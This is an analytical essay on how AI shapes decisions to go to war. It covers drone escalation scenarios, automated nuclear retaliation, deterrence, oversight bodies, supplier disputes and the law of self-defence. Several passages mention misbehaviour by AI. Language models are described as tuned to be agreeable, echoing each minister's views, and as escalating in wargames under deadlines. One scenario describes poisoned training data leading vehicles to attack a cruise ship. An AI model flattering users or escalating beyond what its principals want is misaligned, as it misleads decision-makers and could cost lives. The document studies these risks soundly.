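State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside A's territorial waters. They move closer and use active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, to learn about B's vehicles and their weapons. State B has trained its vehicles to jam any adversary's sonar, so they jam it. State A has trained its vehicles to treat jamming as hostile, and they fire warning shots. B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they fire missiles and sink A's vehicles, although neither government chose to fight.

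Each rule looks reasonable by itself. Both states tested their vehicles, but neither expected them to meet another state's uncrewed vehicles. The warning shots failed because a warning shot works by frightening a crew and making them think about what will happen if they stay. B's vehicles had no crew and treated the warning shots like any other shots.

SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions, and inadvertent when a state does not expect its actions to cause it. Deeks's scenario is closest to inadvertent escalation, because every vehicle did what its owner had trained it to do, and removing every fault from both fleets would not have prevented the battle. Zatsepina is mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation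 in nuclear crises, where systems may work as intended and still misread the other side.

The vehicles also had little need to respond so quickly. Nobody was on board, so B risked losing only equipment by waiting, whereas a warship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile that would kill them. Radio works poorly underwater, so the vehicles could not easily have asked for instructions. But B could have programmed them to retreat from warning shots, which would have given both governments time to find out what had happened.

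In a brief for Erskine's policy report, Deeks recommends that close allies test how their AI systems interact, including when the systems act as adversaries. She also advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people, because an adversary may forgive human error more readily than machine error. Allies would find some dangerous combinations of rules through these tests, but they would not learn how an enemy's vehicles respond to jamming, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

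The scenario is invented, so it cannot show how often such encounters would get out of control. It also ends before the governments respond. They would still have time to treat the battle as an accident, whatever the law says about who was responsible. But they would have to deal with sunken vehicles and a public demand for an answer, whereas an hour earlier they would have had only an unwelcome sonar signal to discuss.

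### Preparing for the loss of a leader

Petrov's reasoning would be dangerous if an enemy began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Such an attack would look much like his false alarm, and leaders who waited for more evidence might not live to respond. The main ways governments can prepare for it are to disperse their leaders, delegate authority to subordinates in advance, or automate retaliation.

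Leaders who disperse are harder to kill all at once, but they also have more trouble deliberating. In one room they can argue with each other and look at the same map, but they make a single target, as Khamenei and his advisers did. If they separate and use phones, they may reveal where they are. Messengers, such as those Mojtaba Khamenei relies on, avoid this risk but are slow. If a note takes half a day to reach a hidden leader, that leader has half a day less to respond to a crisis. So AI that makes leaders easier to find can leave them less time to decide, even when nobody attacks.

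Pre-delegation solves the problem of slow messages by letting subordinates act without them. Iran's 31 provincial Revolutionary Guard commands are an example. The danger is that more people can then make the fatal mistake. Suppose that in a crisis each of 31 commanders has a 1% chance of attacking when the leadership would not have wanted it, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such attack is

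1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%.

The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a system can be unsafe even when each commander is careful. Pre-delegation also makes wars harder to end, because a leader who agrees to a ceasefire must reach every commander who could break it.

The Soviet Union went further during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a communications link to the leadership. If there wasn't, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Perimeter automated this transfer of authority, but a launch still required the official to act. The system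 may still exist in some form.

Perimeter could reduce the pressure on a leader. A leader who was unsure about a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if the warning proved true. In a case like Petrov's, this would have been a good reason not to launch. Moscow did not tell Washington about the system during the Cold War, so a large part of its value may have been to reassure Soviet leaders.

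Both conditions could be met without an attack. A false detection and a broken link are unlikely to occur together by chance, but a single accident, such as the explosion of a Soviet warhead near a command centre, could have caused both. The official in the bunker would then have had to decide whether a war had begun, with almost no way of finding out.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version to deter an attack on Washington. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Those promises would be hardest to keep if leaders believed that an enemy could find and kill them within minutes. Governments rarely disclose such arrangements, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the strike on Khamenei has led any of them to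 reconsider.

### Threats that a leader cannot take back

Automatic retaliation can also serve an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy both countries. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a nuclear decision to a computer might have the same effect, since fear of destruction would not stop the computer from attacking.

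They tested this in three experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected such an attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

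| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but the difference could be chance |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

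In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Participants also thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by over 13 points. Between 42% and 47% still supported using force, so automation made the threat more effective but not decisive. The second experiment used milder wording, leaving out a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

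The members of parliament are the group closest to real decisions, but their results are the hardest to explain. An automated threat made them less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The politicians may also have found an automated threat easier to cite when explaining to voters why they had backed down.

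Another possible reason is that each member of parliament read both versions, while members of the public read only one. People who see both can often guess which difference interests the researchers, and this may affect their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz needed this design because their sample of politicians was small, and they cite research defending such designs. A larger experiment in which each politician saw only one version would be more convincing. In a later article in *War on the Rocks*, Schwartz and Horowitz say more simply that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down, but among the politicians only the willingness to back down increased.

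Participants were also told that the system was on, whereas any real aggressor would have to convince its opponents of this. In a real crisis, NATO would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a secret way to switch the system off, and such doubts would probably make the effect smaller.

The scenario bears on the question of time mainly because Putin would make his decision before the crisis reached its worst point. If the Russian system then mistook a flock of birds or a training flight for NATO aircraft, nobody would have the chance Petrov had to stop and question the warning. The threat is frightening because it allows no pause, so an aggressor who added a reliable human check would also give up some of the advantage.

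### Does AI make deterrence less stable?

Zatsepina argues that AI undermines deterrence by making decisions faster and more opaque when the two sides already misunderstand each other. Much of her article is about Russia, where the word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means something closer to restraining. Russian doctrine includes taking the initiative to restrain an opponent before it acts. Western governments tend to think of deterrence as a threat to respond, so they could mistake a Russian move meant to restrain them for preparation for an attack.

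Software could make this worse if its developers built Western assumptions into it. For example, a NATO system might be trained to treat the movement of certain missiles as a step towards using them. If Russia moved them to warn NATO to stay out of a regional war, the system would report a high probability of attack. An experienced Russia analyst might recognise the warning, but could need an hour to read the reports and make the case. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping adversaries uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation, so a quick and confident interpretation from software would often rest on guesses about what Moscow had deliberately hidden.

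Zatsepina relies on official documents and earlier research, and she does not claim to show how Russia uses AI in practice. She explains how a misunderstanding could happen, but people also misjudge each other's intentions without AI. To test whether AI makes such misunderstandings worse, researchers could ask analysts with and without AI software to interpret the same ambiguous Russian moves, then compare their interpretations with those of people who know Russian doctrine well.

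She accepts that AI could in theory stabilise deterrence, but thinks this would require conditions that rivals rarely have, such as transparent algorithms, agreed rules and mutual trust. Some uses, such as jointly checking an arms control agreement, do require these conditions. Her argument is less convincing for others, because a government that used AI to avoid mistaking sunlight for missiles in its satellite data would make war less likely even if its enemy did not trust the software.

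In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala points to the growing importance of non-nuclear weapons that can threaten a nuclear force, such as precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. If a country's satellite is attacked, its leaders might have only minutes to tell whether the attack is part of a conventional war or the first step in blinding the country before a nuclear strike. Zala therefore wants governments to assess the risks of AI in these systems too, including those belonging to allies without nuclear weapons. He also sees a benefit. AI that detects unusual patterns could make a state more confident that its own weapons would survive an attack. Unlike a faster alarm alone, that confidence gives leaders a reason to wait.

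Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are the most hopeful of the contributors to Erskine's project who write about nuclear crises. They hope AI can encourage what they call security dilemma sensibility, an awareness of an adversary's fears, but they do not want it to replace diplomacy. *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of their research, stresses that AI cannot feel fear or trust and should complement human judgement. Wheeler and Holmes also warn in Erskine's report that relying too much on data could weaken the personal relationships through which leaders learn to trust each other.

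The Cuban Missile Crisis, one of their examples, shows how this could help. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Many of his advisers had at first favoured an air strike. In those six days, an AI system could have prompted the advisers to consider how Soviet leaders saw the American missiles in Turkey, and they could have discussed whether that mattered. If leaders had only half an hour after a nuclear warning, the same question would probably be useless, because nobody would have time to check the answer.

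This difference explains much of the disagreement. Zatsepina is mostly concerned with systems that interpret signals under severe time pressure, while Wheeler and Holmes are concerned with an adviser that widens a discussion. All three may be right about the uses they have in mind. But militaries are most eager to buy systems that are meant to be fast, and a government that buys them for their speed may never use them for the slower work that Wheeler and Holmes describe.

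Poor evidence about past crises also limits both kinds of system. Zatsepina notes that many near misses may still be secret, and that gaps users don't know about may bias a model's recommendations.

### When faster analysis gives leaders more time

Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide when the deadline is fixed. An incoming missile lands at the same moment whether staff take eight minutes or four to prepare for the leader's decision, so the leader can use every minute they save to think. Early warning of an invasion also gives leaders more time. If Rhombus did forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, its client had four months to threaten sanctions, send weapons or talk to Moscow.

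Analysis that reveals a brief opportunity leaves leaders less time to decide. Israel and the United States had no reason to attack at a particular hour of the morning until they learned that Khamenei's meeting would be held then, which gave them a deadline. AI that tracks leaders and mobile missiles will create more such deadlines, because its purpose is to find targets before they move. The same software may therefore give more time to a government trying to avoid a surprise and less to one considering an attack.

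Two rivals can also cancel out each other's gains. Suppose each needs 12 hours to analyse a move by the other and prepare a response. If State A uses AI software to cut this to four hours, it has eight more hours to think, provided it doesn't act sooner. If it does act sooner, State B has to worry about a move that could come eight hours earlier, and will want the same software. Once both have it and act after four hours, neither has an advantage, and both have lost eight hours in which one might have contacted the other.

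Saving time also helps little if nobody can check the result. An officer can open a satellite image that the software has flagged and see in a minute whether it shows missile launchers. A 70% probability of attack, given without evidence, might take hours to examine because the officer would first have to find out where the number came from. In a short crisis, a slower system that shows its evidence may leave more time to decide than a faster one that does not.

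Governments can set aside some of the time AI saves them for deliberation. Outside a missile attack, a leader could receive the analysis at once but wait until a fixed hour to decide. Meanwhile, staff could look for innocent explanations and contact the other side. Waiting would be hardest for a leader considering a strike on a target that is about to move. The delay might mean losing the target, but it would also give the leader time to ask whether the war would be worth starting if the target escaped. Governments should also avoid telling a language model that a decision is urgent when it isn't. GPT-5.2 escalated far more in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

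## How does reliance on AI change the institutions that decide on war?

Even a leader who takes time to think depends on what others have prepared. Agencies, ministries, military staffs and lawyers decide which reports reach the leader, argue over what they mean, and keep the records that an inquiry may later examine. AI changes this work too, and the effects could outlast any one crisis or leader.

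### A government is more than its leader

Agencies often disagree, and governments sometimes encourage them to. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength, which it then revised. Many of Team B's claims later proved exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith produced its own account of Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Feith said criticising the CIA's intelligence was healthy, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration already preferred.

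If each agency runs its own AI system, agencies will still disagree, and each will have its own figures to cite. Suppose three systems put the chance of an attack by a neighbour at 10%, 40% and 70%. The first may be forecasting an attack within a month and the second within a year, while the third may count cyber attacks. Their average, 40%, would then be meaningless because the figures measure different things. The disagreement is useful if staff find out what causes it, but it also lets a minister pick the figure that suits a decision already made. A single shared system would avoid conflicting figures, but its mistakes would affect every agency.

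### From embedded software to weaker restraint

In a brief for Erskine's policy report, Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that AI could make states less willing to hold back from war, even if every leader involved still believes in restraint. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems spread through the whole process of deciding on war and become part of how the state works.
2. The state's procedures and culture change as a result.
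3. The state becomes worse at learning from its own conduct.
4. It then responds less to norms of restraint, the shared expectation that states go to war only under strict conditions, such as in self-defence and as a last resort.

The first step has been called "Borgs in the org", after the part-human, part-machine Borg of *Star Trek*. A president can send a human adviser out of the room, but can't remove the influence of software that has already sorted the intelligence, ranked the threats and shaped the options.

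The third step depends on "institutional learning", in which a state examines what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture, so that the change lasts after the people involved have left. The main example is Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which the government announced in 2009. Its 2016 report found that Britain had gone to war in Iraq before exhausting peaceful options and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how advice and information move through government, and in 2018 the Ministry of Defence published a handbook that encourages staff to challenge plans.

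Erskine and Davis expect AI to obstruct institutional learning in four ways. One is that new systems reroute information, which can break existing chains of command and the reviews attached to them. Another is that opaque software hides part of the reasoning, so an inquiry might find that a system rated the risk of attack as high but never learn why.

The state may also build deference to machines into its procedures, for example by giving staff less time to check certain outputs. Suppose staff at four desks check each output, and each desk has an independent 50% chance of catching an error. An error then reaches the leader about 6% of the time. If staff at every desk trust the software more and catch only 20% of errors, that rises to about 41%. If a new rule instead removes two of the desks, an error gets through 25% of the time, even if the remaining staff are as careful as before. Training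 could make staff less likely to trust the software too much, but it wouldn't restore the checks that the rule removed.

Finally, machine learning relies on past records, so it may favour what states have done before and make new approaches harder to see. Erskine and Davis call the combined result institutional atrophy. They claim that learning is necessary but not sufficient for a state to adopt norms of restraint, because a state can also examine its conduct and decide to defend it. They add that the norms themselves could decay if many states lost the ability to learn.

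### Which steps have evidence?

| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes embedded | Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems in American targeting | That the same will happen in decisions to start a war |
| Procedures and culture change | Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike | That AI, rather than haste or budget cuts, causes governments to drop checks |
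| Learning weakens | No comparison of institutions with and without AI | The whole step |
| Restraint weakens | Chilcot shows that a state can examine its conduct against norms | That worse learning leads to more wars |

The strike on the school in Minab supports part of the argument. The Pentagon's civilian-harm team for the region had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the site. But officials traced the cause to an old database entry and to an analyst's correction in a separate system, so opaque software did not prevent them from finding it. By late November, the main obstacle to public learning was that the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and it could have withheld a report on a purely human mistake just as easily.

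The claim about conservatism is also uncertain. A language model trained on old texts can still suggest options that a ministry has never tried. A system that favours precedent might also restrain a leader who wants to do something unusually reckless.

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, expects AI to improve learning. In Erskine's report, he proposes using it to help military institutions adapt, partly by connecting lessons from tactical units with decisions about strategy. He stresses that the result will depend almost entirely on people and culture. After Minab, Palantir added a feature that looks for reasons to reject a target. This is the kind of lasting change Ryan hopes for, but it was made by a supplier and concerns how to fight. It might help the military avoid another Minab without helping the government examine why it went to war.

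### The people who connect developers with users

Müller and colleagues draw attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation. Most writing on military AI overlooks them and covers only the developers who build the system and the users, such as ministers and generals, who act on its output. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, engineers or interface experts. They have to explain to developers how a war cabinet works and to ministers what a model can't do, and people rarely notice them when they do this well.

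Integrators are needed because officials can misread a warning even when the software works as intended. Suppose developers score each warning from 0 to 1 for how closely events resemble the run-up to past attacks. A minister sees 0.7 and reads it as a 70% chance of war, though nobody has calculated that probability. An integrator should discover the problem by asking the developers and the minister what the number means, then change the display or remove the score.

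The staff who relied on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike made a similar mistake. An integrator's job is to close the gap between what users expect and what a supplier provides.

Müller and colleagues give an example that did not involve AI. In 2025, senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. An official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Signal's encryption worked, but no one had checked whether an app on an ordinary phone was suitable for planning a military operation.

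Integrators may not have the power to prevent such mistakes. Some are outside contractors, and a minister who dislikes their advice can overrule or dismiss them. They also can't test a system on many users, because only a few people ever decide on war. If they add too many safeguards, a powerful user may switch to a public chatbot. When the US military tried out a planning system in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided its more complex method.

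Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" for integrators, running from the first discussion of a system to its emergency shutdown. The first is to consider whether to build the system at all. For a government adapting an off-the-shelf language model, they suggest recording its inputs and outputs, watching for updates that change its behaviour, and requiring several people to verify its advice independently before an attack. These precautions are sensible, and industry has used earlier versions of the pillars. But the example they give for war is hypothetical, and a checklist does not protect an integrator who tells a president to stop using a tool the president likes.

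### Groupthink, training and minimum standards

Groupthink is the tendency of a group to value agreement so much that its members stop raising doubts. AI could make it worse if everyone in a meeting has read the same summary or, less visibly, if each person consults a chatbot beforehand. Müller and colleagues warn that developers tune language models to be agreeable and convincing, so several ministers could arrive with seemingly separate analyses that mostly repeat each minister's own opinion.

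Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor at the University of Tokyo, argues in Erskine's report that governments should put as much effort into training analysts as into training models. Heng wants officials to learn how AI works and how to think about uncertain futures. Role-playing exercises are one way to teach this, since they let officials follow a bad recommendation and see the consequences without starting a war.

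In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a little background in AI deferred to it most. If learning about AI caused this, a one-day training course could make officials more deferential.

Heng therefore also recommends a "challenge function", a group whose job is to question AI-assisted analysis. Britain's Ministry of Defence created an office for net assessment and challenge in 2022, and American intelligence researchers are developing AI to critique analysts' reports. Leaders can ignore a challenge group that is too far from them, but one that is too close may start to share their assumptions. Team B shows that a group set up to disagree may also replace a fair estimate with a worse one. Governments should score the challengers' forecasts as well as the analysts'.

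Osonde Osoba proposes a minimal AI governance standard for military institutions, adapted from the private sector and meant to build a culture of accountability that combines technical knowledge with trained judgement. In Erskine's report, Osoba argues that technical explanations of opaque software will not solve the accountability problem alone, and recommends regular exercises in which a team looks for blind spots that AI has created. Osoba is less worried than Erskine about deskilling, and sees it as something that comes with useful specialisation. That view is reasonable for routine work, but a government still needs people who can do the work when the software fails.

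Osoba also raises the objection that the proposal could weaken deterrence. If slow procedures delay a state's response, an adversary may think it can seize territory before the state acts. The delay depends on when the checks take place. A state can test a model and write down its limits in peacetime, so these checks don't slow its response in a crisis, but requiring a committee to approve every output could.

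### What would an inquiry find in the files?

An inquiry can't question software the way it questions a minister, so it depends on the records. The final answer from a language model is not enough, because the same model may answer the same question differently. Suppose it recommends force in one answer out of five. An official who wants a war and asks ten times has an

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance of getting at least one such answer. If the official files only that one, the record will be genuine but deeply misleading. A useful record would include every question and answer, the version of the model and the data available to it. Even then, investigators could not reproduce the advice if the supplier had withdrawn that version.

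Sarah Logan, an international relations scholar at the Australian National University, argues in Erskine's report that intelligence agencies can't easily get enough data to build their own language models, because companies control most of it and have little commercial reason to cooperate. Agencies also can't easily check what a purchased model was trained on, or whether an outsider tampered with it. Much of the training text is online and in English, so it may include far more about how Western journalists describe a country than about how its own officials talk. Tools such as the CIA's Osiris, which gives sources for its summaries, let analysts check individual facts, but not why a model produced one interpretation rather than another.

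Logan recommends shared rules for buying generative AI and a place where agencies can test tools before buying them. Logan also wants national security agencies to join the government's wider discussions of AI safety instead of receiving a blanket exemption.

### Who is responsible inside the state?

Good records would show how a mistake happened, but not necessarily who was to blame. A developer might have chosen the training data, an integrator set the threshold for warnings, an analyst passed on a warning, and a minister believed it. They may each have acted reasonably, and the software that contributed to the mistake can't be held responsible. Scholars call this a responsibility gap. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) calls it ethically unacceptable for a state to use lethal force when no one can be held responsible for wrongdoing.

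Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, suggests closing the gap by having someone accept responsibility for a machine's decisions, since the machine can't bear it. An AI oversight body would create the conditions for this. In Erskine's report, Sienknecht places this body inside the military's organisation, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. It would advise those deciding whether to use force. Its members would include technical experts, lawyers, ethicists, developers, integrators, decision-makers and people from civil society.

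The proposal would give someone the job of understanding the whole system. This matters because different military branches and intelligence services have their own developers, integrators and users, and a high-level AI office may not oversee them all, as Müller and colleagues note.

But it is hard to hold the body responsible if it can only advise. Blaming its members would be unfair when a president ignores them, and they may become a convenient excuse when a president follows their advice. Erskine warns of a similar danger with AI itself, the illusion that software has taken over responsibility from leaders. One solution would be to make named members responsible for a narrow claim, such as that a system was fit for a particular purpose, while the leader remained responsible for the war.

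### Could an oversight body work in secret, and in time?

Secrecy would limit who could serve on the body and what its members could say. Every member would need access to intelligence, so the government would effectively choose which representatives of civil society could serve. Members who objected to a planned attack could not tell the public. American law already lets a president, in extraordinary circumstances, inform only eight leaders of Congress about a covert action. That is better than informing nobody, but because those leaders must keep the secret, they have little power to stop a determined president.

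If the body were inside the military, it would have easier access but would find it harder to stay independent. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator instead, with the control of nuclear technology as a possible model. A regulator could inspect systems without knowing about a particular war plan. It could also require a new risk assessment after any important change, such as a change to the model, its data or its purpose.

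Urgency is a problem for only some of an oversight body's work. The United States and Israel planned their war on Iran for months, but struck within hours of Trump's order. The body could have spent those months examining any software used to assess Iran or locate its leaders, a job it could not have done properly overnight. In a nuclear attack, a leader might have ten minutes to decide, which is too little time for the body to do anything.

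The body would therefore be most useful before and after a crisis. It could approve systems for particular uses in advance and bar leaders from relying on any others. In an emergency, a small team could check whether the system was operating within its approved limits, such as whether it had recent data on the country involved. The full body could examine the records afterwards. Leaders might still declare an emergency to avoid scrutiny, so someone else should review each declaration within a fixed number of days. If the war had already started by then, the review could affect only whether it continued and how the government made later decisions.

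### When the state depends on a company

A government can reform its own procedures more easily than a supplier's. Hammond-Errey (2026) argues in *Architectures of AI* that technology companies have become national security actors in their own right. AI depends on data, computing power, energy, network connections and skilled workers, and a few companies dominate much of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold an estimated 70% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the computing that customers rent over the internet.

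Hammond-Errey thinks this gives companies three ways to affect a smaller state's decisions on war. They could coerce the state by threatening to withdraw a service, influence it through the information its officials and citizens see, or offer it incentives such as access to better technology. For example, a small country might keep its intelligence data with a foreign cloud company. If the company said it would suspend service in the event of war, the government would have to consider the loss of its own files when deciding whether to fight. The company might prevent a reckless war, or it might leave the country unable to defend itself.

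Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused an emergency request to activate Starlink, his satellite internet service, around Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, because he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. A businessman thus made a decision that people would normally expect a government to make. The precedent is only partial because Ukraine was already fighting, so the refusal affected how it fought and not whether it went to war.

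Chatham House replies that accounts of tech power often overlook how much states still control companies. Indian authorities frequently shut down the internet to prevent unrest, and American export controls have affected where companies build factories and develop advanced chips. But India and the United States are large, and a small state that rents its computing from abroad has far less to bargain with, so these examples fit Hammond-Errey's argument better than they first seem to.

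The US Army also has close ties to technology companies, and has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a unit called Detachment 201. The Belfer Center concludes that national security increasingly depends on such companies' ethical standards and business decisions.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a supplier could limit how the American military used its AI. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Department of War wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either use, but that the military, not a contractor, should decide how to use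 its tools within the law.

On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out where necessary. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

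The dispute supports Hammond-Errey's claim that companies can try to limit what a state does, but it also shows how forcefully a powerful state can push back. It also fits Erskine and Davis's first step, because the military was reportedly still using Claude through Maven when the war began. Even if a president ends a contract with one announcement, staff need months to replace software built into their daily work.

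Anthropic's two limits concerned spying on Americans and firing weapons, so they would not have stopped Claude from advising on whether to attack Iran. Nobody in the dispute was arguing about that use. A legislature could set rules for such advice that bind both the military and its suppliers, so that the limits would not depend on a company choosing to set them or a president tolerating them.

Replacing a supplier can also change the advice a government receives. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the most forceful model chose nuclear options almost three times as often as the least forceful one. A government that switched models because of a contract dispute could get more forceful advice without anyone having decided to seek it.

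## What does the law require, and who answers for a mistaken war?

A state that uses force has to justify it, whichever company supplies the software. No treaty sets separate rules for wars started on a computer's advice, so lawyers apply jus ad bellum, the international law on when a state may use force. They mostly agree on its basic rules, but much less on how to treat a state that acted in good faith on bad information, and AI makes that question more pressing.

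### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may use force on another's territory if the government there consents or the Security Council authorises it. Under Article 51, it may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", or help an ally do so, but it must report any such action to the Security Council immediately.

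The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, counts a use of force as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that force is necessary only when the state has no reasonable peaceful alternative. It is proportionate if the response as a whole is not excessive for stopping the attack. In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled that American attacks on Nicaragua's ports and oil installations could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid to rebels in El Salvador. International humanitarian law has a different proportionality rule, which compares the civilian harm expected from a single attack with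 its military advantage, so a state could obey that rule in every strike and still fight a war that is disproportionate as self-defence.

Lawyers disagree most about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Many accept that it may if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state who protested after British forces destroyed the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. Webster required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time to deliberate. Some lawyers would let a state act at its last feasible chance to defend itself, even if the attack is further off. Roscini notes that even the right to act against an imminent attack remains contested, and finds no legal basis for using force against one that is merely possible.

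The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a neighbour is planning an attack for next year but will move its missiles into an unreachable bunker next month. Webster's test forbids a strike now because there is still time to talk. The last-window test might allow it. Better long-range forecasts would therefore give a government that prefers the last-window test more occasions to use it.

### Could an AI forecast show that an attack is imminent?

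Deeks and colleagues think machine learning could help a state estimate how likely it is that an adversary's preparations will lead to an attack. But whether an attack is legally imminent also depends on how much time the state has to prevent it without force. A 60% chance of attack tonight is a much better case for imminence than a 90% chance within two years, which leaves time to negotiate, find allies or go to the Security Council.

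Roscini argues that a bare statement that an attack is 90% likely would not be enough, and that the system would at least have to give its grounds. The International Court of Justice treats necessity as a strict and objective requirement, so a state cannot meet it simply by trusting its software. If the grounds are that crews have fuelled their missiles and received orders to launch, the legal case rests on those facts, which the AI helped by finding. If the grounds are that events resemble the weeks before earlier wars, the case is far weaker. AI could therefore help gather proof of an imminent attack, but its forecast alone could almost never be enough.

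Cyber attacks are a partial exception. Deeks and colleagues expect algorithms to recognise a live attack fairly easily, because it leaves measurable patterns in network traffic. The software would still be detecting an attack that has begun rather than forecasting one.

Roscini also considers an AI system that concludes from a head of state's psychology, past behaviour and military power that this leader will sooner or later attack a neighbour. Some scholars have suggested that better prediction should widen the right to act early, and removing one person might spare thousands of lives. Roscini replies that this means treating a probability as a certainty and allowing an attack on someone who has not broken the ban on force. Even if the forecast were certain, the neighbour would still have to show that nothing short of force could prevent the attack, which is harder to show the earlier it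 acts.

A government also could not safely leave the legal judgement to the software. Deeks and colleagues doubt that programmers can turn disputed ideas such as necessity into precise code, and governments change their interpretations over time. Given the same intelligence, a program built on the last-window test could approve a strike that one built on Webster's test would reject. A minister who saw only the word "lawful" would not know which test the program had used.

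AI may also make the law more demanding. A state has to judge necessity using the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini suggests that AI will make more information available. If software could have shown that the neighbour's troops were going home, a government that didn't use it would find it harder to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

### When a system starts a fight by mistake

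A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The legal scholar Pacholska argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. The standard of care remains unsettled. A mistake counts as a breach of law if the state made less effort to avoid it than this standard requires.

Ashley Deeks explores this with invented scenarios in which State A arms underwater vehicles and lets them fire when they detect an attack. In one, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through A's coastal waters, but a flaw in the system causes A's vehicles to mistake this for the start of an attack and sink the ships. The flaw might come from poor training data, weak testing or overly sensitive settings, and the developers may never find out which.

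In another, State B secretly poisons the data that State A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship from State C, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship and at a naval centre on C's territory, although A has no dispute with C.

Deeks compares three possible standards:

| Standard | Does it excuse an honest mistake? | What the state must do before deployment | Is A responsible for the flawed system? |
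|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No | No particular steps, but it answers for every mistake | Yes |
| Objective reasonableness | Yes, if the state acted in good faith and as a reasonable state would | Use good data, test realistically, protect against hacking and review the weapon's legality | Yes, unless A can show that it took these steps |
| Abundance of caution | Only if the state also made extra checks | All of the above, plus reach very high confidence in the system, hire hackers to attack it and test it against a rival system | Probably, because the extra checks should have exposed the flaw |

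Article 51 can be read to support strict liability, since it allows self-defence only if an attack "occurs", not if a state believes one has. But after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a factual mistake might not make a state responsible, and Britain, France, Germany and several others seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively concludes that the present standard is objective reasonableness. She thinks a reasonable state would make the extra checks, and that other governments that disagree should adopt the "abundance of caution" standard. The same standard would presumably apply if AI had only advised A's leaders to fire.

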